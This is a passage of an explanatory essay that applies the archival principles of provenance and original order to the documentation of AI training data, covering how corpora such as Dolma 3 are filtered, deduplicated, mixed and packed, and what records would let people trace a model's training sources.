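# Provenance and original order applied to AI training data

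## Provenance and original order in archives, and how a training set is made

Archivists arrange records by two principles, provenance and original order. A record's provenance is who made it, in what activity, and who has held it since. Original order is the arrangement that the records' creator gave them. Archivists preserve both because much of what a historian or a court can infer from a document depends on where it came from and what was kept next to it. They developed the principles in the nineteenth century, mainly for the papers of public institutions.

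AI training data raise a similar problem. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Its developers gather trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, then use a series of programs to discard most of the text and rearrange the rest before training. Anyone who later wants to know what the model learned from, such as a novelist with a copyright claim, needs an account of that process. The archivists' principles of provenance and original order could be one way to structure that account.

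### Why archivists keep files together

Suppose a ministry of public works keeps a file on a bridge. The file contains, in this order, an engineer's letter warning about the foundations, a map, a newspaper cutting about a collapse abroad, and the signed building contract. Years later, an archivist who wants to help researchers re-sorts the ministry's papers by subject, putting the letter under "engineering", the map in a map collection, the cutting under "press" and the contract under "contracts". Every sheet survives and is legible, but nobody can now tell whether the official who signed the contract had the warning available, or that someone in the office thought the foreign collapse was relevant to this bridge. The lack of a reply to the engineer in the original file would also have suggested that the ministry never sent one, but researchers can no longer infer this because a reply could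 be under any of forty headings.

That example is invented, but French archivists did much the same thing on a national scale. Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, describes how the Revolution brought the records of royal ministries, law courts, abbeys and émigré princes into one depository, the Archives nationales. Its first two directors, Armand Camus and Pierre Daunou, treated the records as one collection and split it into five divisions: legislative, administrative, domanial (titles to state property), judicial, and a "historical" division for documents that looked interesting. Archivists then sorted by place, date or reign. In many cases, nobody could afterwards establish even which institution a document had come from. Subject order also makes filing inconsistent. An architect's plan belongs equally well under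 the name of the architect or the building, so its place depends on who files it. Leaving it in the city's own file on the construction avoids that choice.

The French remedy was *respect des fonds*, the rule that archivists keep each creator's records together and do not mix them with anyone else's. A fonds is all the records that one creator produced or received in the course of its work. Natalis de Wailly, an official at the Ministry of the Interior, set out the rule in a circular of 24 April 1841. Archivists were to unite all the documents that came from one body, establishment, family or individual, and keep out documents that merely referred to it. A letter about an abbey, for example, does not belong to the abbey's fonds unless the abbey wrote or received it.

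Accounts of the date differ. Schellenberg's *Archival Principles of Arrangement* and *The Archival Paradigm*, a chapter from the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR), credit regulations that the minister François Guizot issued in 1839, though the CLIR chapter gives 1830 in another passage. The 1841 circular is the safer reference point because Duchein quotes its wording and the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *respect des fonds* also gives 1841.

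De Wailly's rule kept each fonds separate but did not oblige archivists to preserve the creator's order within it. CLIR notes that French archivists had largely been rearranging records by subject. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives issued regulations that prohibited both mixing records from different creators and rearranging the records of any one creator. Official papers were to stay "in the order and with the designations which they received" during their use by the agency. This rule was practical because German agencies ran registries, offices that logged every document an agency received or created and gave it a reference under a fixed filing plan, so the records were already arranged. The rule also spared archivists the almost hopeless task of arranging records by subject. Schellenberg points out that nobody can choose good subject headings for a body of records before analysing all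 of it, and that some papers will fit none of them.

In 1898, three Dutch archivists, Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin, published a manual that Barritt's *Coming to America* traces to both the French and German principles. It added a general method at a time when the profession had no common one. Under this method, archivists should base the arrangement of a fonds on its original organization, which mostly matches that of the body that produced it. The manual also ruled out rearranging records to suit historians, a point highlighted in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *Dutch manual*. In 1910 an international congress in Brussels adopted provenance as the basic rule of the profession.

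### When the order is lost

Original order is the order kept by the people who used the records, not one that an outsider imposed later, according to lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario. It may differ from the order in which records reach an archive, because files get jumbled in storage and in transit, and people sometimes re-sort them on purpose. Schellenberg complained of official historians in US federal agencies who rearranged old files by the topics they were writing about, before any archivist had seen them. Archivists therefore look for traces of the original order. Dalhousie University Libraries' guidance page *Original order* lists file numbers, classification systems, naming habits, and the alphabetical or chronological ranges on file labels.

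Archivists disagree about how far to go in restoring a broken order. Muller, Feith and Fruin advised restoring as much of it as possible before deciding whether to depart from it. Duchein rejects this and accepts reconstruction only where it is exact and there is proof for it. He compares their approach to that of nineteenth-century architects who rebuilt old monuments to their "original state" and went well beyond what anyone could know of that state.

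The Dutch town of Dordrecht gives his caution some support. The first professional archivists there, following the manual, broke up the physical arrangement of the town's old records because they could see no system in it. *Dirty Hands*, an article on original order, reports that a reconstruction of this seemingly disordered arrangement gave evidence of how the records were used. The town's administration did not and could not use some of its most critical records, and worked from copies. The case is awkward for both camps, though, because archivists destroyed the arrangement in the name of original order, but a later reconstruction recovered at least part of it.

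Where no order survives, or where the creator never had one, the archivist makes one. Duchein says archivists should adopt a creator's own arrangement only if the creator actually carried it out and kept it up for a fairly long time, it does not mix records of different origins, and it covers all the documents in hand. Otherwise, archivists may arrange the fonds as they judge best, following the agency's internal structure as far as they can. Readers can still find everything on one subject through indexes and catalogues that cut across the fonds without moving the documents.

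The two principles do not carry equal weight. For Schellenberg provenance is inflexible, whereas original order is mainly a matter of use, and he gives a case where the US National Archives rightly abandoned it. The Weather Bureau had sent over old climate reports in an order that made it impossible to find out what data existed for a given place. The archivists kept the series of each agency that had produced reports apart, but they unbound the volumes and re-sorted the reports by state and locality. Schellenberg would allow this wherever records matter only for the information in them. A training corpus that engineers want only for its text looks, on the face of it, like that sort of record, which is a reason not to assume that original order carries over to AI without argument. (Later archivists have raised a different objection, that provenance is itself an interpretation.)

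### The same word in computing

Computer scientists use "provenance" in a narrower sense. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of work on language models, describe data provenance as mainly the origin of a data object, back to its first creation. Developers usually store it as metadata (data about the data). In more complex systems they use a provenance graph, a network that documents how the data moved and how they were processed. A related term, lineage, means the chain of transformations from source material to finished data.

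Provenance in computing concerns how a single object came to have its present form, whereas an archivist wants to know how the object related to everything around it. For the engineer's letter, a computing record might list the sheet that someone scanned, the program that turned the scan into text, and the later program that removed the letterhead. That record could be correct and complete without showing that the letter had been in the same file as the contract. Even if that file were perfectly preserved, it would not show that the scanner had misread a figure, so neither kind of record can replace the other.

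### How developers make a training set

One of the best documented examples is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data (a corpus called Dolma 3), the code, and both the intermediate and finished versions of the models.

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that automatic browsing programs gather. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl dumps, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Their own crawler collected another 238 million academic PDFs. Other parts came from existing datasets. The papers from the preprint server arXiv, which stop at April 2023, came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from RedPajama. Datasets are often built from other datasets in this way, which leads to overlaps. *MobileLLM-R2*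 (2026), a report on small models, uses Dolma 3's web text and two other well-known corpora, and all three descend from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates within and across its sources cut 11.6% of its tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers divide text.

The next step is text extraction. A web page arrives as code, with menus and formatting around the prose, and a program keeps what it identifies as the prose. For the PDFs, the Olmo developers used character recognition software. Choices at this stage affect whether the relations between parts of a source are preserved. For example, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text that keeps questions and answers from the StackExchange forums in the order they have on the site.

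Filtering is the crudest step and removes the most documents. The Olmo pipeline dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognize as English. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Then the developers removed duplicates, in three passes:

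- **Exact copies.** A program computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that comes out the same for identical texts, and discards repeats. Two thirds of the pool went this way, leaving 12.8 billion documents.
- **Near-copies.** A technique called MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording, such as one article on several sites under different headers. From each cluster the developers kept the copy with the latest crawl date, which left 9.8 billion.
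- **Repeated passages.** A last program looked for strings of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, kept at least one occurrence of each and cut the others. This took out 14% of the remaining text, so a document that survives may have holes in it.

An archivist would object to the second pass because it keeps the copy crawled last, which may well not be the page where the text first appeared. The pass also discards the number of copies, even though Ettinger and colleagues regard it as a weak signal of quality. They accepted that loss because they wanted a clean pool in which they could later deliberately repeat the best documents.

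To do that they had to sort. One classifier assigned every web document to one of 24 topics and another gave it a quality score, and the two together split the corpus into 480 bins. (Camus and Daunou had made do with five.) The developers then had to decide how much to take from each source and topic. They trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions, and tested them all. From the results they fitted statistical models that predict a mixture's performance, and they searched for the mixture with the best prediction, under a limit on how often any text could recur. Within each web topic they favoured the higher quality bins and repeated the best text up to seven times. The effect on the main sources was large:

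| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens in the cleaned pool | Tokens in the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion |

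The developers worked out the proportions of web topics in the mix on a different corpus, DCLM-Baseline, because their own web pool was not ready, and they expected the result to transfer. This would be very hard to guess from the finished data.

A program called a tokenizer then converts the text to numbers by splitting it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. Kandpal and colleagues trained their own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, on a sample of their corpus. Models take in tokens in sequences of a set length, so developers pack documents together to fill each sequence.

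*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Gensyn shuffled and packed the training data for its model of 1.6 billion parameters. One random number generator picks which source supplies the next document. A second shuffles the files of each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The software joins the chosen documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and slices the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 inputs and the token that follows each. A window can easily hold the end of a web page and the start of a computer program.

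In most systems, the resulting sequence also depends on how many processors share the work. Donaghy and colleagues removed that dependence by fixing the sequence of windows W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on before dividing the windows among processors. With R processors in parallel, processor r takes window Wₘ whenever m mod R = r, so adding processors changes which one loads a window but not the window's place in the sequence. A seed (the starting number for the random generators) and the manifests (machine-readable lists of what went into the run) fully determine the sequence, so anyone who has both and the corpus can regenerate it exactly.

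Training comes in phases. Olmo 3 began with up to 5.93 trillion tokens of the general mix. Next came 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material such as mathematics, code, and questions and answers. More than half of this was synthetic, meaning that other programs had generated or rewritten it. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, trained it to handle long documents, and training on instructions, preferences and reasoning problems followed. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, stopped the first phase at 5.5 trillion tokens, before the end of the mix. The developers ran its midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, so there was no single order in which it saw the data. The data also has other orders, including its arrangement on the original site and the sequence of the developers' processing steps.

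### Record or reconstruct

Even Olmo 3 does not come with a plain log of the data used to train the model. A footnote describes the published mixes as "reconstructions of the data sampled during our actual training runs". They include all the tokens from training and every document that contributed at least one token. These reconstructions are probably about as accurate as any could be, because the people who made them had access to the code, the data pool and the training run itself.

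Outsiders have less information. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a report on models for text search, describes an attempt to rebuild the training mixture of an earlier system, mGTE, whose developers had described their sources without releasing the data. The team found all 34 public sources, matched the formats, and chose a relevance threshold that brought the result as close as possible to the original mixture. It also replaced the old web-crawl portion with newer and better text, which makes up over half of the rebuilt set. This is sensible for training a good search model, but the rebuilt set is poor evidence of what mGTE was trained on.

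The archivists' old disagreement about restoration therefore applies to training data too. Developers can keep a record while they assemble a dataset and train on it, or they and others can try afterwards to work out, from the finished model or whatever data survive, what the model was trained on and what it learned from which data. Can keeping a record make that later reconstruction unnecessary?

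## What the two archival principles would require of a training set

Respect des fonds and original order both depend on identifying a creator, who is less clear for training data than for a ministry's files. Suppose someone writes a post on a home-repair forum. The company that runs the forum receives the post and puts it in a thread. A crawler copies the page, a filtering team judges the text good enough to keep, and a laboratory mixes it with other text and trains a model on the result. Any of these five could count as the creator.

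A fonds includes what its creator received as well as what they produced, so the post can belong to the author's papers, the forum's database, the crawl and the laboratory's corpus at once. Each has its own original order. In the forum's database it is the thread, in the crawl the sequence in which the crawler captured pages, and in the corpus whatever order the laboratory's programs produced.

If an archive one day takes in a laboratory's files, its archivists should leave the training corpus as they find it, because the mixture is the laboratory's own order and evidence of how it used the text. But the laboratory is also a custodian of other people's records, and in that role it has done roughly what Camus and Daunou did in Paris. So the rule that requires archivists to keep the mixture as the laboratory's record would also require them to undo it for the sake of the original sources. The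 documentation has to cover both the sources and the filtering, because a novelist with a copyright claim needs to know which author and website a text came from, while an engineer trying to find out why a model writes strange legal prose probably needs the filtering team's decisions.

### Why a corpus cannot keep its creators apart

A laboratory could satisfy respect des fonds in storage by keeping untouched copies of its sources in separate folders. But developers deliberately mix the text that goes into the model. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project does this. Its pipeline, Datakit, began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. It deduplicated the datasets together, which removed 2.33 billion documents, and sorted the remaining text into 200 buckets by topic and quality. The team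 then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how well a model would perform under any weighting of the buckets.

Each bucket can hold text from many creators, and the weights apply to topic and quality. The buckets are designed to sort text by subject, which de Wailly wrote his circular to stop archivists from doing. Held also notes that most of the volume came from a handful of open-source laboratories, so even the names of the 152 datasets often identify compilers rather than the people who wrote the text.

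Packing mixes the text further, since one window can hold pieces of unrelated documents. A developer who wanted to keep creators apart would have to fill each window from one source and, to keep them apart throughout training, go through the sources one at a time. Training this way would probably produce a different model. A developer can therefore apply respect des fonds to the training set only by describing which text came from whom.

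### Scott's series system

Archivists in Canberra met a version of this problem in the 1960s. The Commonwealth Archives Office, like its American counterpart, arranged its holdings by record group, roughly all the archives of one department or office. Scott (1966) argued in *The Record Group Concept* that real departments did not fit this scheme. One series of correspondence files ran from 1903 to 1938, and four departments kept it in turn. Filing the series under the last of them, the Department of the Interior, attributed files from 1903 to a department founded in 1932, while dividing it among the four broke up the series and its order. Archivists could not divide some records at all, such as a single-volume immigration register that five departments had kept in succession.

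Grouping records by the office that handed them over worked no better. The Department of the Interior handed over a register of correspondence from 1901 that the Prime Minister's Office had produced and that had passed through three successor agencies. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 are in a similar position. They passed through two earlier datasets, and it would make little sense to treat the compilers of either dataset as the papers' creator.

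Scott stopped using the group as a unit of arrangement. In his system, archivists keep each series intact, with its items in their original order, and give it a number. They can shelve it wherever suits its size or how often people ask for it. They record in registers which agencies and people created or held the series, and a series with four creators appears in the lists of all four. The Canberra office introduced this system as an experiment in 1964 and later adopted it officially.

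Scott printed the registration sheet for the 1903–1938 correspondence files, which filled 1,040 boxes. Most of its fields have an obvious counterpart for a body of training text:

| Field on Scott's sheet | Entry for the correspondence files | Counterpart for a forum export |
|---|---|---|
| Agency recording | Four departments, with dates | The forum's users and operator |
| Agency controlling | Five later departments | Crawler, dataset compiler, laboratory |
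| Order of items | Numerical | Thread, and position in the thread |
| Previous and subsequent series | Earlier and later runs of files | The raw export and its cleaned versions |
| Related control series | Number registers and index cards | Index of web addresses, list of duplicates |

Scott's series system is a better model for training data than the fonds. It allows several creators, so nobody has to choose between the author and the crawler. It also records where files are stored separately from where they came from, so a developer can store text in topic buckets without losing its provenance. Scott's archivists could number a series before they had worked out who created it, which would help with the large amount of web text that arrives without an identified creator.

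However, Scott's system agrees with the traditional principles only if archivists respect "the physical integrity of the record series". The boxes in Canberra could stand anywhere because nobody disturbed the files inside them. A training pipeline shuffles the files themselves, drops most of them and cuts passages out of others. A laboratory that wanted to follow Scott would therefore have to record the original position of every item, which Scott did not need to do because an item's place in the box already showed it. Recording this for 1,040 boxes of paper would have been laborious, but a computer can store it in a few bytes per document.

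Polden, in *The Record Group*, treated the proposal as a challenge to widely accepted principles of arrangement. Smith, in *A Case For Abandonment of ‘Respect’ Part II*, favoured keeping the last order in which an office actively used its records, without physically rebuilding earlier ones. On that view, a laboratory should preserve the training order and describe the earlier arrangements in words. The idea of linked descriptions lasted, and the International Council on Archives cited *The Record Group Concept* in its 2016 draft of Records in Contexts, a model for archival description.

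If an archive's catalogue burns, a fonds kept together on a shelf still shows which papers belong together. Once a corpus has been shuffled, only its descriptions record this, so they need to be at least as durable as the data.

### Three orders

"Original order" could mean at least three things for a training set, and developers lose each of them at a different point.

| Order | How developers lose it | Record that would preserve it |
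|---|---|---|
| Source order: the arrangement the text had where collectors found it | They collect pages singly, extract the text without its links, and shuffle | Site, thread, position, parent item and capture date for every document |
| Assembly order: the sequence of collecting, filtering, removing duplicates and mixing | They overwrite the input of a step with its output and keep no notes | A manifest for each step, with code version, settings, checksums and a list of what the step removed |
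| Training order: the sequence in which the model received its examples | They finish the run and keep only the model, or only the unshuffled data | A list of sequences by training step, or the random seed with the exact code, tokenizer and files, plus a log of interruptions |

Source order is often cheap to keep if somebody thinks of it early enough, as the makers of the Common Pile did for StackExchange.

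The order of assembly steps needs its own record because the same steps in a different order can produce a different corpus. Suppose an article appears on a respectable site and, in a later crawl, on a spam site. A team that filters first removes the spam copy and keeps the other. A team that first removes duplicates, using Olmo 3's rule of keeping the latest copy, keeps only the spam copy and then filters it out, losing the article entirely. Both teams could accurately publish the same list of programs and settings, so the list alone would not explain the difference.

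The most careful early treatment of training order was meant to make comparisons fair. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six models of a billion parameters on six well-known corpora. They recommended keeping the data order the same where possible, so that differences in what a model received most recently would not distort the results. None of the four earlier benchmarks in their comparison had required this. Fixing the order of the documents is not enough, because packing joins documents together and cuts them into sequences. A different tokenizer changes the documents' lengths, and so changes where the cuts fall. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also had to fix the tokenization, the maximum sequence length and the random seed, and write loading code whose order did not depend on the number of devices.

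Training order is also the one that ordinary record-keeping is most likely to leave out. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools for tracking data provenance reconstruct transformations accurately but usually stop where model training begins.

### One post through a small corpus

An invented example shows what each record does. A team builds a corpus from a home-repair forum export, a general web crawl and out-of-copyright novels. In one forum thread, a user asks whether old treated fence posts are safe to burn in a stove. Ana answers, "I've done it every winter for years and never had a problem." Someone else replies, "Don't. That wood has arsenic in it."

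1. **Collection.** The team gives Ana's post the identifier F-2207. It records the site, the thread, the post's position, the question it answers, the date, the terms of use and a checksum (a short code that changes if the text changes). Without the thread and position, all that remains is a cheerful sentence about an unspecified "it".
2. **Extraction.** Ana had quoted the question above the answer. The extraction program strips quotations, so the question disappears from the post. The manifest for this step gives the program's version and settings, with checksums before and after. Without it, nobody can tell whether Ana or the software left the question out.
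3. **Filtering.** A rule removes texts of fewer than ten words, and the warning about arsenic has seven. The team logs the rule and the identifier of everything it removed. If it had not, the corpus would look as though nobody had ever contradicted Ana. The engineer's letter about the bridge raised the same difficulty, because a missing reply is evidence only if one knows that nobody took it out.
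4. **Removing duplicates.** Another website had copied Ana's answer, and the crawler captured that copy after the forum export. The team keeps the latest version, so F-2207 goes and the copy, W-90311, stays. A log lists the two as duplicates. Without the log, Ana's words count as the other site's text, and if Ana asks the team to remove them, a search for the forum's identifiers finds nothing.
5. **Mixing.** A classifier puts W-90311 in a bucket of good home-and-garden text, which the mixing plan repeats three times. The team records the classifier's version, the bucket and the number of repeats. Without these, a reader would assume one copy.
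6. **Packing and shuffling.** The mix comes to 100 million tokens, or about 24,400 windows of 4,096 tokens. Ana's three copies land in windows 2,951, 9,310 and 18,204, the last of them straight after a chapter of a Victorian novel. The team keeps the seed, the tokenizer version and an index from windows to identifiers. Without them nobody could find the copies or their neighbours.
7. **Training.** The model takes 256 windows per step, so the copies are due at steps 12, 37 and 72. At step 40 a machine fails. The team goes back to a version of the model saved after step 30, but the loading program carries on with the data for step 41. The surviving model therefore never learned from the data of steps 31 to 40, which included one of Ana's copies. Only the run log shows this. Every other record is accurate, and together they give three copies when the right number is two.

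With these records, someone could start from window 18,204 and work back to the warning that the filter removed. Some of the records are easier to replace than others. If the team keeps its raw files, code, settings and seeds, it can regenerate a lost log by rerunning everything from extraction to shuffling. It cannot rerun the machine failure, or the collection, since the forum may have changed or closed, so records made at the time matter most for those two events.

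### How much space the records would take

Records this detailed would probably be small enough to keep. For example, a training run of 10 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 has about 2.4 billion sequences. A list of them in training order, at 8 bytes each, takes about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, would take 40 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much.

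The other records are larger, but still small next to the data. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 10 billion of them, and an index at 16 bytes per document takes 160 gigabytes. Source details such as the web address and thread might need 200 bytes per document, or 2 terabytes in total. Olmo 3's cleaning discarded about 243 billion web documents, and a log with a 10-byte entry for each, containing an identifier and a reason code, would add 2.4 terabytes.

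Instead of the 20-gigabyte list, a developer can keep only the random seed, which takes a few bytes, along with the exact versions of the code and files. Donaghy and colleagues made OPEN-1B's sequence reproducible this way. But if the laboratory later deletes a single document after a legal complaint, the text after it moves up and the boundaries of the following windows shift, so the seed no longer reproduces the original sequences. A stored list and index would still be correct for everything that remains. Since the list and the seed both take little storage, it seems sensible to keep both.

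### Record formats in use

Developers can build on existing formats. PROV, a general data model recommended by the web standards body W3C, describes things, the activities that produced them and whoever was responsible. This is close to the archivist's idea of provenance. In C2PA's system of signed manifests, a file's manifest lists earlier files as ingredients. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this system to datasets, so an unpacked dataset can list the compressed file it came from. Three newer designs deal with AI training more directly, at different levels of detail.

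**Apache Sourcelume** records provenance at the level of whole datasets. It became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open source software, in August 2026. It adds a layer for signing and publishing records to existing standards for describing datasets (Apache Software Foundation, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, 2026). *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) explains its two record types. A `ProvenanceRecord` covers one dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence. A `TrainingProvenanceRecord` covers a model, whose producer lists the datasets by identifier, with token counts and shares, and sets a disclosure field to `complete`, `partial` or `undisclosed`. Nierbeck and Goodyear compare it to the ingredient lists that software companies publish for their products, and they include a small demonstration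 of the software creating a record.

A producer who has to choose `undisclosed`, the last of the three settings, at least makes the gap visible and countable. Producers will probably use `partial` often. Prelude 9B, which the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released in December 2026, would need it for now. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the consortium published training logs, intermediate versions of the model and the data for the main training phase, but was still preparing the final phase's data for release.

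Sourcelume's developers tried the dataset record on a public Danish corpus, DFM Mímir, using the tables in the corpus's report. This shows that the format can describe a real corpus, but the resulting records are careful transcriptions, made afterwards, of someone else's account. Token counts and shares are also totals, so for the stove example such a record would give the proportions of forum posts, web pages and novels, with Ana's answer counted somewhere in the web total.

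**The *SLAI T-Rex* manifests** document individual runs and files. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The work had five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples, conversion of the model files, deployment and evaluation. As soon as a stage finishes, software writes a manifest with the actual file paths, the main settings and links to earlier stages. The team treats this manifest as authoritative "rather than any later reconstruction". One copy stays next to the files it describes and another goes into a central registry, which reduces the risk of loss that comes with Scott's registers.

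Each link in the chain also carries a confidence label. `exact_manifest` means one stage directly read the manifest of the stage before. `path_match` means the software inferred the link because the second stage loaded its model from the location where the first had saved one. `missing` means there is too little information, and the team reserved a fourth label, `inferred_from_log`, for future use. Archivists similarly record how they know where something came from. However, the link between the two training stages is a `path_match`, and the paths would still match if somebody had saved a different model to the same location in between. Scores can also lose their connection to a model, because the deployment manifest is an optional input to the evaluation stage.

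The T-Rex training schedule shows why a plan cannot replace a record. For the first 30% of steps, the mix was to be 35% mathematics, 35% code, 20% general text and 10% operations research. In the second stage, the operations research share was to rise steadily to 40%. Problems in that stage came in three formats of increasing difficulty, and more than 85% of the model's programs for one format had to run before it moved to the next. The developers set this rule in advance but could not know at which step the model would pass, so someone with the full schedule but no log could not tell when the harder problems began.

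**Audit trails** record events and decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single running log for the whole life of a model. Each entry has a time, an event type, the person or system that acted, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a code computed from the previous entry so that later changes can be detected. For pretraining, the log should cover the source, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, the policies for filtering and removing duplicates, the resulting dataset versions, and enough of the training setup to repeat the run.

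This mainly adds human decisions to the log. Approvals, waivers and formal statements are entries like any other, each with an owner and a reason. If somebody allowed a dataset with doubtful licensing into the corpus, the log should show who did so and on what conditions. In the stove example, it could show who set the ten-word minimum and why. Archivists see this as central to provenance, which includes the activity that produced a record as well as the chain of files. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open source library to show that the logging is practical. A developer can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code.

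None of the three alone would let a reader trace window 18,204 back to the missing warning. Sourcelume covers the sources, the T-Rex manifests cover the stages of a run, and the audit trail covers the decisions, but the warning would appear only in a list of the individual documents that the filter removed. A developer still has to add that list, which is also the largest part of the record.

### When the model writes its own training text

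Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of log because the model writes much of the training text during the run. The model answers a set of prompts, and a grader, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model writes the next batch.

The creator is easier to identify here than for web text, because each answer comes from one version of the model. The log has to record that version, the prompt and its source, the generation settings, the answer, and the output of any tools the model used. It also needs the score, the version of the grader that gave it, and the training step that used the result. Where people supply the judgements, Ojewale and colleagues would log where that feedback came from and what developers made from it, such as sets of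 preferences, reward models trained to imitate them, and later training runs that use either. A reward model has its own training data, so its provenance becomes part of the provenance of every answer it scores.

A log has to list which checks the grader applied, because a score of "passed" is not enough on its own. *SLAI T-Rex* uses an invented example to explain the similar automatic checks on its generated training documents. The problem was to choose which of three sites to open to serve three areas at the lowest cost, and the correct answer is 590. A program that left out the cost of opening a site gave 315, and one that ignored the sites' capacities gave 565. Both faulty programs, like the correct one, could run without errors and report an optimal solution, so a log that recorded only "ran successfully" could not distinguish them from the correct program.

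A random seed is also much less useful here than in pretraining. A tiny numerical difference between two machines can change one word of an answer, which can change its score, then the next version of the model, and then everything that version writes. It is safer to store the text itself. For example, a million prompts with 16 answers each, at 4,000 tokens per answer, come to 64 billion tokens, or about 256 gigabytes. The log should include bad answers too, because some methods score each answer against the others for the same prompt, so even a bad answer affects what the model learns.

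## The case for relying on records kept while the data are assembled

The records would fit on a few disks, but keeping them takes staff time, and nobody would read most of them. A developer might prefer to skip them and investigate later if a question comes up. People who regard records made at the time as the only authoritative account reply that lost context is difficult or impossible to restore, that nobody can rerun training to find out what happened, and that the origin of data can matter even when the content looks harmless.

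### Tracing licences after the fact

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, has twice tried to restore lost context on a large scale. It looked mainly at licences, the terms on which a dataset's creator lets other people use it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into, say, a helpful assistant. Developers often build a collection by repackaging other people's datasets, sometimes several times, and a licence can be lost or changed each time.

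The annotators traced the licences by hand. For each dataset, they collected every licence they could find on GitHub, on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing datasets and models), on sites that index research papers and in the collection itself. Then they looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data, since a licence in a code repository may cover only the software. They accepted a Hugging Face label only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. Where a dataset had several licences, they classed it by the strictest.

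More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on GitHub or Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licences the team checked, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. Tracing reduced the share of datasets without a licence from over 72% to 30%.

The annotators recovered more than half of the missing licences, which counts against the claim that lost context is gone for good. But they relied on what the authors had written elsewhere, in a paper or on a project page. The same audit used GPT-4 to list each dataset's topics from a sample of 100 examples, which works because topics are in the text. A licence is somebody's decision and can't be worked out from the examples. For the remaining 30%, it is hard to tell whether the authors never chose a licence or chose one and the evidence has been lost.

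Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 108 text collections containing 3,717 datasets, along with 95 speech and 104 video datasets. This time the annotators also read the terms of each dataset's original sources, which could mean following a chain of repositories, websites and papers, a search that Longpre and colleagues describe as onerous. Only 25% of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, carried a non-commercial restriction from at least one source. Often the restriction applied because a company's model had written some of the examples, and the company's terms forbid customers to use its output to build a competitor.

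That result complicates the case for relying on records made at the time, because such records contain only what their creators knew and bothered to write down. A dataset's licence is its creator's own statement, and many of these licences omitted restrictions that the creators could have looked up. Across text, speech and video, the licence was inconsistent with the sources' terms for over 55% of the content. Whether such terms bind anyone is legally unsettled, but a reader who relied on the licence alone would not know the issue existed.

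Tracing forwards, from a dataset to the models that used it, is harder. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody could list all those models because no software linked the dataset to its derivatives. They find that current tools for tracking experiments and storing models still only partly record such links.

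This evidence suggests that experts can often restore context for well-known datasets, but they have to search for each one separately, whereas noting the licence on the day of the download takes one line in a file. Both audits covered popular public datasets, which tend to have papers and project pages to search, so context is probably harder to restore for private or obscure data.

### Rerunning the training

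Cesarano and Monperrus also give the boldest version of the argument about rerunning. When a company publishes ordinary software with its source code, other people can often recompile the code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published program. A difference is a sign of tampering. They argue that this check fails for AI models because training is non-deterministic, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, the numbers that make up the model. They therefore call the record "the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be", where a checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

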